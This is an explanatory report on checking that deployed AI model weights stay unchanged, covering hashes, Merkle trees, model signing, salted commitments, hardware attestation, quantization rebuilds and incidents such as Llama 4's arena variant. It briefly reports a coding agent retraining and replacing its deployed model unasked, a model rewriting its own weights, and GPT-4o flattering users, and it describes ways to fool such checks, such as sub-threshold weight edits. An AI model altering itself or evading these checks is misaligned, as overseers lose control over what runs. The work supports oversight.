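# Verifying that deployed AI model weights have not changed: hashes, hardware attestation and inspection

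## What would a rule against changing AI weights ask a verifier to check?

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Together with the model's architecture, which specifies the calculations that use those numbers, they determine how the model responds to a user's input. A large language model has billions of weights, stored in ordinary files that an engineer can copy, edit or overwrite. Verifying deployed weights means checking, from outside the company that runs the model, that the files in use are still the ones that were tested and approved.

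Those files normally stay the same between releases. Inference, the running of a trained model, ordinarily reads the weights without changing them. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual sequence, in which the developer trains, freezes, evaluates and then deploys the model. Updates come as new versions that the developer trains away from users and can test before release.

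Continual learning would remove that separation, because the model's weights would change during deployment based on how it is used. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the difference with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. A frozen CodeBot keeps the same weights for months, until its developers gather programmers' feedback and build version two. A continually learning CodeBot updates its weights whenever a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion, so the model at month six differs from the model at month one and from the one that evaluators saw. A chatbot can recall a user's name or read an uploaded document without continual learning, because it is looking up text and its weights stay the same.

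No AI lab had released a general-purpose model that learns this way when the law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) reviewed the field in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, although the coding company Cursor was already updating one of its specialised models several times a day. In November 2026, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) still described the ordinary language model as one that developers train once and freeze. Its experiment suggests that changing such a model afterwards may take few resources. The researchers gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its graded answers to practice mathematics problems, and a small budget of test runs. Without any training run, the model wrote new values into some of its own weights and raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems by 6.6 points, to 63.8%. The model withdrew its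 edit in five of eight sessions, and a smaller model from the same family submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. But each of the sessions that produced the largest gains needed only a few hours on a single graphics processor, and the edited model has the same shape as the original and needs no more computing to run. An observer who watched only for training runs or a jump in computing would probably miss the change.

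### What the rule would forbid, and why

A freezing rule would require a deployed model's weights to stay identical to the approved version, the exact set of weights that passed the tests, unless a change receives new approval. The rule would bind the operator, the party that runs the model. It would forbid further training on user feedback, direct edits, quiet substitution of a cheaper or newer model, and continual learning of any kind. The operator would be in breach even if it did not intend the change. The security company Irregular found in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* that a coding agent given a routine maintenance task could retrain and replace the deployed model without being asked to.

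A rule against changing the weights would still let an operator change everything else, including the standing instructions put in front of each conversation, stored memories, searchable documents and output filters. Any of these can alter what users get, so an operator could comply fully and still offer a product that behaves differently from the one evaluators tested.

The case for such a rule is that a government institute's report on a model's dangers is useful to the public only if the model it tested is the one that goes into use. When CodeBot refuses a request, for example, users push back, many of them for honest reasons. If it learns from user satisfaction, it gradually learns to give in, while the report still describes a model that refuses. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that the weights that carry safety training are not isolated from the weights that carry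 everything else.

Freezing a model's weights also prevents useful updates. A CodeBot trained in January has no training data on a software library released in March, and it keeps repeating a mistake that its users have corrected a hundred times. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists gentler options, such as limiting how far a model may drift before someone must test it again, or requiring logs of what it has learned, but considers none of them fully developed. A freezing rule is cruder, but compliance with it is a yes-or-no question. Confirming compliance would not show that the rule makes anyone safer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns more generally that checking whether a party obeys a technical rule does not establish that the rule serves its purpose.

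### A mismatch in practice: Llama 4

In one well-documented case, the model a company tested was different from the one it released. On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights, for anyone to download. In the announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena. This website rates models by having people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The rating belonged to "an experimental chat version" rather than the model Meta had released for download.

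Users noticed, and LMArena responded within days. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, it wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the model on the site, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was customised to optimise for human preference. LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. These contain longer and more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, confirmed in Patel's interview *Mark Zuckerberg* that it had been relatively easy to tune a version of Maverick for the top of the ranking, and that the released version had no such tuning. Patel remarked that Maverick stood at number 35 by then.

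Accounts differ on how serious this was. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* accuses Meta in its title, but reports that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model as experimental. Yann LeCun was harsher. On leaving as Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks. But he may not have had first-hand knowledge, since The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he had recently said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. The safe reading is that the tested weights and the released weights differed, that Meta disclosed this in a phrase most readers would pass over, and that there was no rule against changing the weights.

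Because Maverick's weights were public, LMArena could respond by adding the downloadable version to its site and ranking it separately. Nobody outside the company can do that with a closed model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta had tested on LMArena before the Llama 4 release. It also found no guarantee that a model on the public leaderboard matched the one that the same company sold to programmers. Many of the paper's researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

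LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* required a model served by a third party to "remain static" for as long as it was listed. The site is now called Arena, and its policy, updated in April 2026, covers models that appear there shortly before their public release. The maker must confirm in writing that the version on Arena is identical to the one released, and Arena removes the model from the ranking if they turn out to differ. The policy does not describe a technical way to check whether the versions match.

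### Four claims

To replace that written promise with evidence, an operator would have to support four claims:

1. This file is the approved version.
2. This server loaded that file.
3. These answers came from it.
4. No other, undeclared model is running.

None of these conditions guarantees the next. A company can keep a copy of the approved version in storage and load something else. It can also load the approved version but route questions to another machine, or use the approved version to answer an auditor while serving everyone else a modified one. The Llama 4 case failed the first condition, since the released file was not the one LMArena's voters had tried.

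Cryptographic hashes provide evidence about the file. A hash is a short value that a public procedure computes from data of any length. In practice, changing even one bit of the data changes the hash, and if the procedure is sound, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash or recover the file from its hash. The verifier (whoever checks the operator's claim) can therefore record the approved version's hash as a reference hash and compare later hashes against it. Computing the hash of a very large model takes some organisation.

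A hash identifies a file but doesn't show whether anyone has approved it. A regulator could show that it has approved a model by digitally signing the model's reference hash. A digital signature is a value that the signer computes from the data with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the data and that it has not changed since.

A commitment is a published value that binds its author to some data without revealing the data. An operator that commits to its weights before testing starts cannot later present different weights as the ones tested.

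The server is in somebody else's building, so the usual proposal for checking whether it loaded the file is to have its hardware report on it. A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from the people who own and operate it. An attestation is a report, signed by the hardware, of which software it started in that environment. With suitable software, the report can also cover the weights, so the verifier relies less on the operator's word and more on the chip maker's.

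Attestation also helps link answers to a model, but other methods can test that link directly. A verifier with access to the approved version, or a trusted party acting for it, can rerun a recorded computation and check whether it gives the recorded result, which is called re-execution. The operator can supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was done correctly and reveals nothing else about its secret inputs. An outsider with neither this access nor a proof can question the model over time and look for shifts in its answers. This requires no cooperation but yields only statistical evidence.

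Checking that nothing else is running requires different evidence, because no report from a declared server can rule out an undeclared one. Baker and colleagues divide this work into accounting for everything that known data centres do and checking that nobody has hidden others. They consider mostly physical and human evidence, including taps on the cables between chips, power meters, interviews with staff, whistleblowers and national intelligence. They cover only activities that use thousands of AI chips for months. Checks at that scale would catch a secret model serving the general public but could miss a modified copy for a few favoured users, which could run on far fewer chips.

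### Who is checking

How much of this evidence a verifier can get depends on its powers. Customers have hardly any. They see only the answers they pay for and whatever the operator chooses to publish, and if they are suspicious they can leave or perhaps sue under a contract. LMArena was in much the same position. But customers also need less evidence, because they only need to check the model behind their own answers, not whether the operator is running an undeclared model elsewhere.

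A domestic regulator that can inspect and fine is much better placed, supposing a law grants it those powers over AI weights. It can demand records, send inspectors into the building and question employees. Its technical checks do not have to defeat every trick, because penalties also deter cheating and, as Baker and colleagues note, the rules can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. A large number of models would strain a regulator, however. Wilf-Townsend observes that if each user's copy of a model learned separately, there would be at least as many models as users.

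A rival state cannot fine the operator or inspect its facilities uninvited, and the operator's own government may be helping to hide the breach. The rival state may also have reason to distrust the chips that produce the attestations. Yet it may need the evidence most, because it could end up at a strategic disadvantage if it holds back its own AI while the other state secretly does not. In 2025, Baker and colleagues considered the hardest case, a state determined to conceal violations, and concluded that verification could eventually work through several independent layers of evidence. They judged that the layers that depend on chips and sensors would probably remain open to circumvention until research had advanced considerably. Whistleblower programmes and interviews were closer to ready, but their effectiveness was unclear.

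All of these verifiers could compare files more easily if the operator gave them the weights. Operators of closed models understandably will not do this. Anyone with a copy can run the model without having paid for its training, or retrain it until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and the owner cannot get the copy back. Meta accepted this when it put Maverick up for download, but a company that sells access to a closed model would be giving away its product. Giving a copy to a regulator also creates another copy that could be stolen. Between rival states, the verifier itself may be the one trying to steal the weights, which is why Baker and colleagues treat the protection of models, data and code as a condition that any scheme has to meet. Even a regulator with a full copy, who would know exactly what the approved version is, would still have to find out what the servers were running.

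## What do a hash and a signature prove about a set of weights?

The usual function for computing a reference hash is SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 256 bits, normally written as 64 letters and digits. Once the regulator has recorded the hash of the approved weights, an attacker who wants to replace them needs a different file with the same hash. A function that makes finding such a file infeasible has second-preimage resistance. *Hash Functions*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, gives SHA-256's second-preimage resistance as 256 bits minus an allowance for the file's length. For a 140 GB model the allowance is about 31 bits, so the attacker would need roughly 2^225 attempts.

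A dishonest developer has an easier task, because it makes the file that the regulator will approve. It could search for a harmless model and a harmful one that share a hash, then submit the harmless one. Resistance to this attack is called collision resistance, and SHA-256 provides 128 bits of it. This is the relevant figure for a freezing rule, because the developer and the operator are often the same company. 128 bits is still ample. A billion machines, each trying a billion files a second, would need around ten trillion years to make 2^128 attempts, provided nobody finds a flaw in SHA-256.

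### Why one changed weight changes the whole hash

SHA-256 processes a file in 64-byte blocks, each of which holds 32 weights at two bytes per weight. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes the general construction. The software pads the file to a whole number of blocks, mixes the first block with a fixed starting value, and then mixes each result with the next block. The last result is the hash. Flipping one bit of a block flips about half the bits of the result, in no useful pattern, so changing a single weight alters the value carried into the next block and every value after that.

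Changing a single weight alters the hash as completely as swapping in another model, so the verifier can tell that the file has changed but not whether the change is trivial or serious. The hash also depends on the bytes in the file, not on how the model behaves. Saving the same weights in another file format changes it, and so does quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits.

### From one file to a tree of hashes

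Most models consist of several files: the weights, a configuration file that describes the shape of the network, and a tokenizer that cuts text into the pieces the model reads. The weights are often split across many files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) mentions that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, recommends chunks of about 20 GB.

A manifest deals with this by listing every file with its hash. Hashing the manifest gives one value for the whole set. Signing each file separately would be weaker because, as Red Hat points out, people could mix correctly signed files that do not belong together. For example, an operator could deliberately run the approved weights with a tokenizer from another release, and each file's signature would still be valid.

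With only a manifest, checking any part of a 20 GB file means reading all 20 GB. A Merkle tree avoids that. The software cuts the file into small blocks and hashes each one, then packs those hashes into new blocks and hashes those, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left.

A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each fills 140 GB. The Linux kernel documentation describes a layout that uses SHA-256 and blocks of 4,096 bytes (4 KB). Each hash is 32 bytes long, so a block holds 128 of them, and each level of the tree is about 128 times smaller than the one below.

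| Level | Number of 4 KB blocks | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Model file (leaves) | 34,179,688 | 2,048 weights per block |
| 1 | 267,029 | hashes of the model's blocks |
| 2 | 2,087 | hashes of level 1 blocks |
| 3 | 17 | hashes of level 2 blocks |
| 4 | 1 | hashes of the 17 level 3 blocks |

The root is the hash of the one block at level 4. The four levels together take 1.1 GB, which adds about 0.8% to the model's storage.

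To check a block of weights, the verifier hashes it and compares the result with the entry in the level 1 block above, then hashes that block and checks it against the next level, and so on up to the root. This takes five short hash calculations and 16 KB of the tree, and a server can do it for each block as it reads the file. An inspector could also use the tree for spot checks, seeing only 2,048 weights at a time.

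A spot check is more likely to detect a change that affects more of the file's blocks. If 1% of the blocks have changed, a random sample of 300 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time, and ordinary retraining changes far more than 1%. If only one block in a file of about 34 million has changed, a sample of 300 has about one chance in 114,000 of including it, so ruling out a small edit requires hashing the whole file.

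The root of the tree differs from the plain SHA-256 hash of the same file and depends on the block size. Gan and Ghodsi, for example, use 8,192-byte blocks by default, which would give a different root for identical weights. A regulator therefore has to record the hashing procedure along with the reference hash, or an honest operator could fail the check.

### Signing the manifest

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has an open format for signing models called OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented it in June 2025. It works as follows:

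1. The signer's software hashes every file in the model and writes a manifest of file names and hashes.
2. It signs the whole manifest with the signer's secret key.
3. It saves the manifest and the signature in a small separate file, together with the public key or certificate that a recipient needs for the check. The model's own files stay as they were.
4. The recipient's software checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected signer. It then hashes the files on disk again and compares them with the manifest.

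One missing file is enough to make a signature check fail, even if the weights are intact. In a Red Hat demonstration, a small signed IBM model passes verification at first but fails after someone deletes its configuration file.

The signer can use a plain key, a certificate or a key held in a separate security device, according to Sigstore's documentation, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025). With each option, the company must guard a secret for months or years, and anyone who steals it can sign anything in the company's name.

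To sign a model with Sigstore, an open-source signing project, a person logs in through a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, or an automated training job identifies itself. Sigstore then issues a certificate tied to that identity, which lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the signature and certificate go into a public log so that a rogue insider cannot secretly release a model as the company's own. The log accepts new entries but no deletions. It helps only if somebody reads it, and Sigstore advises signers to watch for unexpected uses of their identity. A regulator could also use the log as a dated record of which versions a company has signed.

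The chip maker NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, and anyone who downloads one can check it against NVIDIA's public certificate. The catalogue includes a 131 GB version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with a "Signed" badge. The signature is NVIDIA's, so it shows that NVIDIA published those files. Checking whether they match Meta's original would require a hash or signature from Meta.

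Elsewhere, adoption looks tentative. Google's model-sharing site Kaggle tried signing models automatically on upload, but OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes this as a prototype. Sigstore still labelled its software "alpha" in October 2025, and PyPI's *recent updates for rh-model-signing* (2026) lists Red Hat's version as a "Tech Preview" in April 2026. Both NVIDIA's catalogue and Kaggle's experiment serve people who download models, whereas customers of a closed model receive no files to hash.

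### The cost of hashing a very large model

Hashing takes time because the processor has to read every byte. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025), who work at Intel, estimate that an ordinary processor can need several minutes to hash a 100 GB model and tens of minutes for one approaching 1 TB. A company that hashes its model once, at release, will hardly notice, but the time adds up if it keeps many versions and checks them often. Spoczynski and Melara estimate that hashing 10,000 variants of 50 GB each would take 50 to 100 hours of calculation.

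Much of the delay comes from hashing the file in sequence, where each block can be processed only after the one before it. Software can instead hash the leaves of a tree, or separate pieces of a file, at the same time. An early project page from Sigstore gives 2.1 seconds for signing a 14 GB model, while Gan and Ghodsi report up to 26 seconds for hashing a much smaller one in sequence. The set-ups differ, so the exact ratio means little.

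In October 2025 Gan and Ghodsi presented a method that moves the hashing to the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that also runs the model. Each GPU thread hashes one block, and the threads then combine the results in pairs until they reach the root. With SHA-256, a workstation GPU was between 1.1 and 30 times as fast as an ordinary processor, and the A100, a data-centre GPU, was up to 52 times as fast. The paper's headline figure of 269 times is for a different hash function, SHA-3. The speedup is smaller for SHA-256 because ordinary processors have special instructions for it.

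The fastest variant needed only 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL, the largest model tested. GPT2-XL has 1.6 billion weights, so applying these speeds to a model many times larger is an extrapolation. Spoczynski and Melara propose a similar method for Intel's GPUs and say it cuts the time to check a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds.

Hashing the weights on the GPU, where the model will run, also gives an attacker less time to alter them after the check. If the main processor checks a file and then copies it to the GPU, an attacker can alter the weights between the two steps.

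None of this helps if the person running the check is dishonest. Gan and Ghodsi assume a trustworthy user who is worried about receiving a tampered model. Under a freezing rule, the operator controls the machine and may be the one tampering with the model. The operator also knows the expected hash in advance, so it can send the regulator those 32 bytes without hashing the weights.

### Publishing a hash of secret weights

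A company can publish the hash of a closed model without helping anyone to rebuild it, since NIST puts the strength of SHA-256 against working backwards from a hash to a file at the full 256 bits. But a bare hash does let people test a guess. Anyone with a candidate file can hash it and see whether it matches. Nobody is going to guess 70 billion weights from scratch, but they may have a leaked copy, and a thief could use the published hash to prove to buyers that stolen weights are genuine. If a company were secretly selling a free, downloadable model under its own name, anyone could discover this by hashing the public models. (The company's customers might consider that an advantage.)

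Publishing more of the hash tree would reveal more about the weights. Gan and Ghodsi offer a separate hash for each layer of a model, so that an auditor can confirm which layers a developer retrained. If a company published these hashes for a model built on a public one, outsiders could also see which layers it had retrained.

A salted commitment prevents this kind of testing. The company hashes its weights to get a value *h*, picks a random 32-byte number *r*, called the salt, and publishes

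C = SHA-256(*r* ‖ *h*)

where ‖ means that the two values are joined end to end. Somebody with a leaked copy can compute *h* but not C, because they would have to guess *r* as well, and there are 2^256 possibilities. The company still cannot change its mind later. To pass off other weights as the committed ones, it would need a different *r* and *h* that produce the same C, which would be a collision.

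When the regulator needs the reference hash, the company gives it *r* and *h* in confidence. The regulator recomputes C and checks that it matches the published value. It can then use *h* in inspections without having seen the weights. To know that *h* belongs to the model that evaluators tested, the regulator also needs someone it trusts to compute *h* from the files used in the tests, or to be present when the company does.

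A company with secret weights should not simply publish an OMS signature, since the manifest contains bare hashes. Even if the company publishes only a log entry without the manifest, anyone with the leaked files could try to reconstruct the manifest and test the signature against it, which might be enough to confirm the leak. The company could sign C instead, or keep its own private log, which Sigstore supports.

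### What a valid signature does not prove

Meta could have signed both versions of Llama 4 Maverick, the one on LMArena and the one it released, and both signatures would have been valid. Comparing the two manifests would have shown that the weights differed. But a signature on a stored file is no evidence that any server has loaded that file.

A signature also does not show that a model is safe, because someone can sign a model with a hidden flaw as easily as any other. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), states that signing does not in itself guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. A signer can attach claims about these properties, such as a test score. The signature then shows who made the claim, but the recipient has to decide whether to believe it. If a claim turns out to be false, CoSAI's remedy is to trust that signer less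 in future. This may be enough between companies that want to keep doing business with each other, but it is weak for a regulator overseeing an operator that profits from cheating, unless penalties come with it.

An insider can alter a model's weights before they are signed, and an honest company may then sign the altered version without knowing. Models pass through several hands before release. For example, Google (2025) describes one team training a large model and a separate team adapting it to particular tasks. Gan and Ghodsi mention a case in which an intern sabotaged models inside ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so its signature cannot reveal earlier tampering.

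A regulator's signature on the reference hash would remain mathematically valid even if the regulator later withdrew its approval, so verifiers would also need an up-to-date list of approvals.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes extending signatures from the stored file to every answer the model gives. It describes a chain of signed records for the training data, the weights, any quantized copy, the deployment and each answer. Each record contains the hash of the one before it. A customer could read the hash of the weights from the record attached to an answer and compare it with the hash of the approved version.

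This is an individual draft and not a standard. Sharif, of the company CyberSecAI, submitted it in March 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The cover page lists its intended status as "Standards Track", but that is the author's intention and not an IETF decision. Like other such drafts, it may be cited only as "work in progress", and its printed expiry date was 2 October 2026. The IETF has published a finished architecture for logging signed statements, written by Lasker (2026) and others in one of its working groups, but it covers supply chains in general.

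Sharif's chain would also depend on who controls the key that signs the answers. The deployment record can include a hardware attestation, but without one that prevents the operator from accessing the key, the operator could run a modified model and attach the approved hash to every answer. If a regulator learned of the swap in some other way, the signed answers would still be useful because the operator could not easily deny having made the false claim.

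## What counts as an unchanged model?

An operator can fail a hash check without having trained the model further. Before deploying a model, engineers often convert its files to the format their software reads, split the weight matrices so that several chips can share the work, and quantize the weights to save memory. Each of these steps produces files with new hashes. An operator can also pass the hash check while offering users a different product, by changing something other than the weights.

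An operator can convert or split a model's files without changing any weights. The verifier can then agree with the operator on a standard order, reassemble the weights and hash only their values. Quantization is harder to handle because it irreversibly discards information. A 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of sixteen values and takes up about a quarter of the space of a 16-bit original.

A quantized copy of a model, which stores the weights at lower precision, can behave differently from the original. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested this on three small chat models. The 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts (requests written to get around a model's refusals), compared with 45.0% for the original. In a different test, Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant answer, and the 4-bit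 version of Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content more often than the original (24.2% versus 18.0%). The third model showed no significant change, and another common 4-bit format shifted neither Llama nor Qwen. None of the 8-bit copies shifted significantly.

Other evidence suggests that rounding can undo safety work. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which quantized models recovered up to 83% of the sensitive information that earlier training had removed. A regulator therefore has good reason to treat a quantized copy as a new version until someone has tested it.

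### Rebuilding a quantized file

An operator could show that its 4-bit copy came from the approved weights by letting an outsider repeat the conversion and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured how often outsiders could do this for models that people download. They looked at GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers. Publishers usually make GGUF files with the open-source program llama.cpp.

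In August 2026 Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and dropped two that contained no weights. For each of the other 198 they read the header of one file and the repository's description page, looking for four things:

- the original weights
- the version of the program that quantized them
- the calibration file, if the publisher used one (it records which weights matter most when the model runs on sample text)
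- the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and settings used to build the quantizing program itself

None of the 198 repositories recorded enough information for a bit-for-bit rebuild under this protocol. The file format partly determined this result, since GGUF has no field for the program's version or its build environment. Nineteen description pages named the version, but none gave the full environment. The original weights and any calibration file were obtainable for 148 repositories. The result therefore reflects poor record-keeping, and a person willing to guess the missing settings can rebuild some of these files.

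Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories whose publisher discloses more than most. Using only the published information, they matched one. Once they supplied two missing settings, they matched seven of the eight on a standard PC processor and five on an Arm processor. The eighth file was made with an older version of llama.cpp that adapts itself to the machine it is built on, and none of their six builds reproduced it.

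One missing setting was the recipe, because the publisher had stored some parts of the model at higher precision than the file's "Q4_K_M" label implies. The other was floating-point contraction, which determines how many times the processor rounds when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Suppose the processor keeps three significant digits and computes 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. It gets 0.01 if it rounds the product to 5.61 before subtracting, but 0.0088 if it rounds only at the end.

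Rounding differences matter because the program stores weights in small blocks that share a scale, and it tries several scales to find the one with the least error. When two scales are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the program chooses, and therefore the values it stores for the block.

A single compiler setting turns contraction off. With contraction off, all four formats that Liu and Tsai tested came out identical on an Apple machine and a Linux PC, whereas three of them had differed by default. With the setting on, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 0.06%, from 10.744 to 10.750, which is within the measurement error. Liu and Tsai measured perplexity on only one model, with 1.5 billion weights. The setting was not llama.cpp's default, and a proposal to adopt it was still open in September 2026.

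The calibration file is another obstacle to rebuilding a model. When Liu and Tsai recalculated one from the same sample text, none of its 186 entries exactly matched the published version. Quantizing with the recalculated file changed 141 of the model's 335 grids of weights. A publisher that wants others to rebuild its model therefore has to supply the calibration file, not just the sample text.

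### Why a tolerance is weaker than an exact match

A regulator could avoid some of this trouble by accepting any copy that is close enough to its own rebuild. Legitimate changes look different from tampering. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, the change in rounding altered 0.22% of the weights, most of them very slightly. Anyone tampering with a stored 4-bit value has to move it by at least one whole step, which is typically about 20 times as far. The regulator could count the larger differences and reject a file that has too many.

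But the limit has to be loose enough for every build environment an honest operator might have used. Liu and Tsai set theirs to accept the differences among five pairs of environments, which left room for about two million one-step edits scattered through the model.

An attacker who chooses the weights carefully needs far fewer edits than one who scatters them. Liu and Tsai edited only the row of weights that represents a single word, keeping each change below the threshold. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and all three of their statistical tests missed the edit. The same attack failed to change the model's answer to "two plus two equals". With exact rebuilding, any edit changes the hash, so the attacker has no allowance to exploit.

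Even an exact rebuild does not protect against a developer that prepares the original weights maliciously. Researchers have built models that behave well at full precision but misbehave after an honest quantization. A rebuilder would reproduce the harmful file and report a match, so someone also has to test the quantized copy.

### Three ways to approve a converted copy

The simplest remedy is to register every file the operator deploys. Evaluators test each quantized copy, the regulator records its hash, and nobody needs to prove how the operator made it. This fits Kaya's conclusion that each build has to be compared with its original. The drawback is the amount of testing. An operator that runs one model on several kinds of chip may need several versions, and it may want a new one whenever its engineers find a more compact way to store the weights.

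A third-party rebuild of the file could reduce the paperwork but would not replace the tests. The operator would sign a manifest that lists the original weights, the recipe, the calibration file and the build environment. Independent rebuilders would repeat the conversion and publish whether they got the same hash. One honest rebuilder is enough to expose a false claim. But every rebuilder needs the full weights, which is usually unacceptable for a closed model. Liu and Tsai tested only llama.cpp, which quantizes on CPUs, and methods that run on GPUs may not give repeatable results.

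For closed models, the operator could have the conversion attested. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe how this would work:

1. A trusted execution environment starts an approved conversion program and proves to the operator that it has done so.
2. The operator encrypts its weights and sends them in.
3. The program decrypts the weights, quantizes them and hashes both versions.
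4. It returns the quantized version, encrypted, to the operator and publishes a signed statement linking the two hashes.

The verifier learns that one file came from the other without seeing either, but has to trust the hardware's maker, which was Amazon in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype. Running that prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (pieces of text), compared with $0.12 on a GPU, mostly because it used ordinary processors. Those figures are for answering test questions, whereas a conversion has to run only once per file.

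Schnabl and colleagues also suggest that the operator could deploy the full model but have the quantized copy audited, using the signed statement as evidence that the audit is a valid approximation. Kaya's results make this look unsafe. The 4-bit Llama refused more jailbreaks than the original, so testing the quantized copy would have made the full model look safer than it was.

For a closed model with a few deployed versions, registering and testing each file seems the best choice. Attestation becomes more useful when the regulator also wants to confirm that a new file was made without further training.

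### Lineage fingerprints

Another way to cope with changing files is to look for a pattern in the weights that survives conversion. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, compute such a fingerprint for each block of a network. They multiply the block's output weights by its input weights, which gives a square matrix *M* with *d* rows. Separately trained models share a tendency towards large values on the diagonal of *M*, so they remove the average diagonal value:

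R = M − (tr(M) / d) · I

Here tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The method compares *R* between two models block by block and averages the similarities. A score near 1 indicates shared ancestry, and one near 0 indicates separate training.

On test models with about 30 million weights, the score perfectly separated a model's descendants from independent models and from models trained only to imitate its answers. The descendants included copies that the researchers had quantized, pruned (by setting some weights to zero) or trained further. The method also correctly identified which three of ten public models were related to Meta's LLaMA-2.

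The same tolerance means the fingerprint cannot confirm that nothing has changed. An operator that retrains its approved model breaks the freezing rule, but the retrained model would still count as related. A fingerprint could help after a hash check fails, by indicating whether the operator altered the approved model or replaced it with an unrelated one. The verifier, or someone it trusts, needs both sets of weights to compute the fingerprint.

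### The same weights in a different system

Chatbot users interact with a whole system, and the model is one part of it. A rule that freezes the model still lets the operator change the rest, including the system prompt (the standing instructions), memories, documents and filters. The operator can also give the model tools such as web search, or add a router that sends some questions to a different model.

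An operator could retrain its model without changing the approved file by using an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the software combines with the main ones when it runs the model. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a common kind of adapter stores two smaller grids, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, and the software adds their product to the original. The two smaller grids hold 65,536 numbers, 0.4% of the original's 16.8 million, but they can alter the effect of every weight in it. A freezing rule should therefore cover every learned number that enters the calculation, wherever the operator stores it.

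Several recent incidents show why it matters which part of a system changed. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and it began flattering users and endorsing their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update involved new training, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version reached all users on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday OpenAI edited the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

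A verifier comparing hashes would have seen a new value when the update arrived and the old value again after the rollback. Sunday's prompt edit would not have changed the hash. The product's name would not have shown the update either, because OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024 without changing the name. But a hash would have shown only that the model had changed. OpenAI's own tests of the update had looked good, although some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, so a regulator relying on similar tests might well have approved it.

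Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, went wrong twice in 2025, and both times xAI blamed causes outside the model. On 14 May it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about baseball and television. xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). The company attributed the change to an employee and admitted that its code review had been circumvented, according to Arab News' *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial politics was 'unauthorized'* (2025). xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts from then on.

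In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a software update that restored old instructions for 16 hours, and said the update was "independent of the underlying language model", according to iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). In the explanation that Willison (2025) reproduced, the instructions included a statement that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and a direction to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

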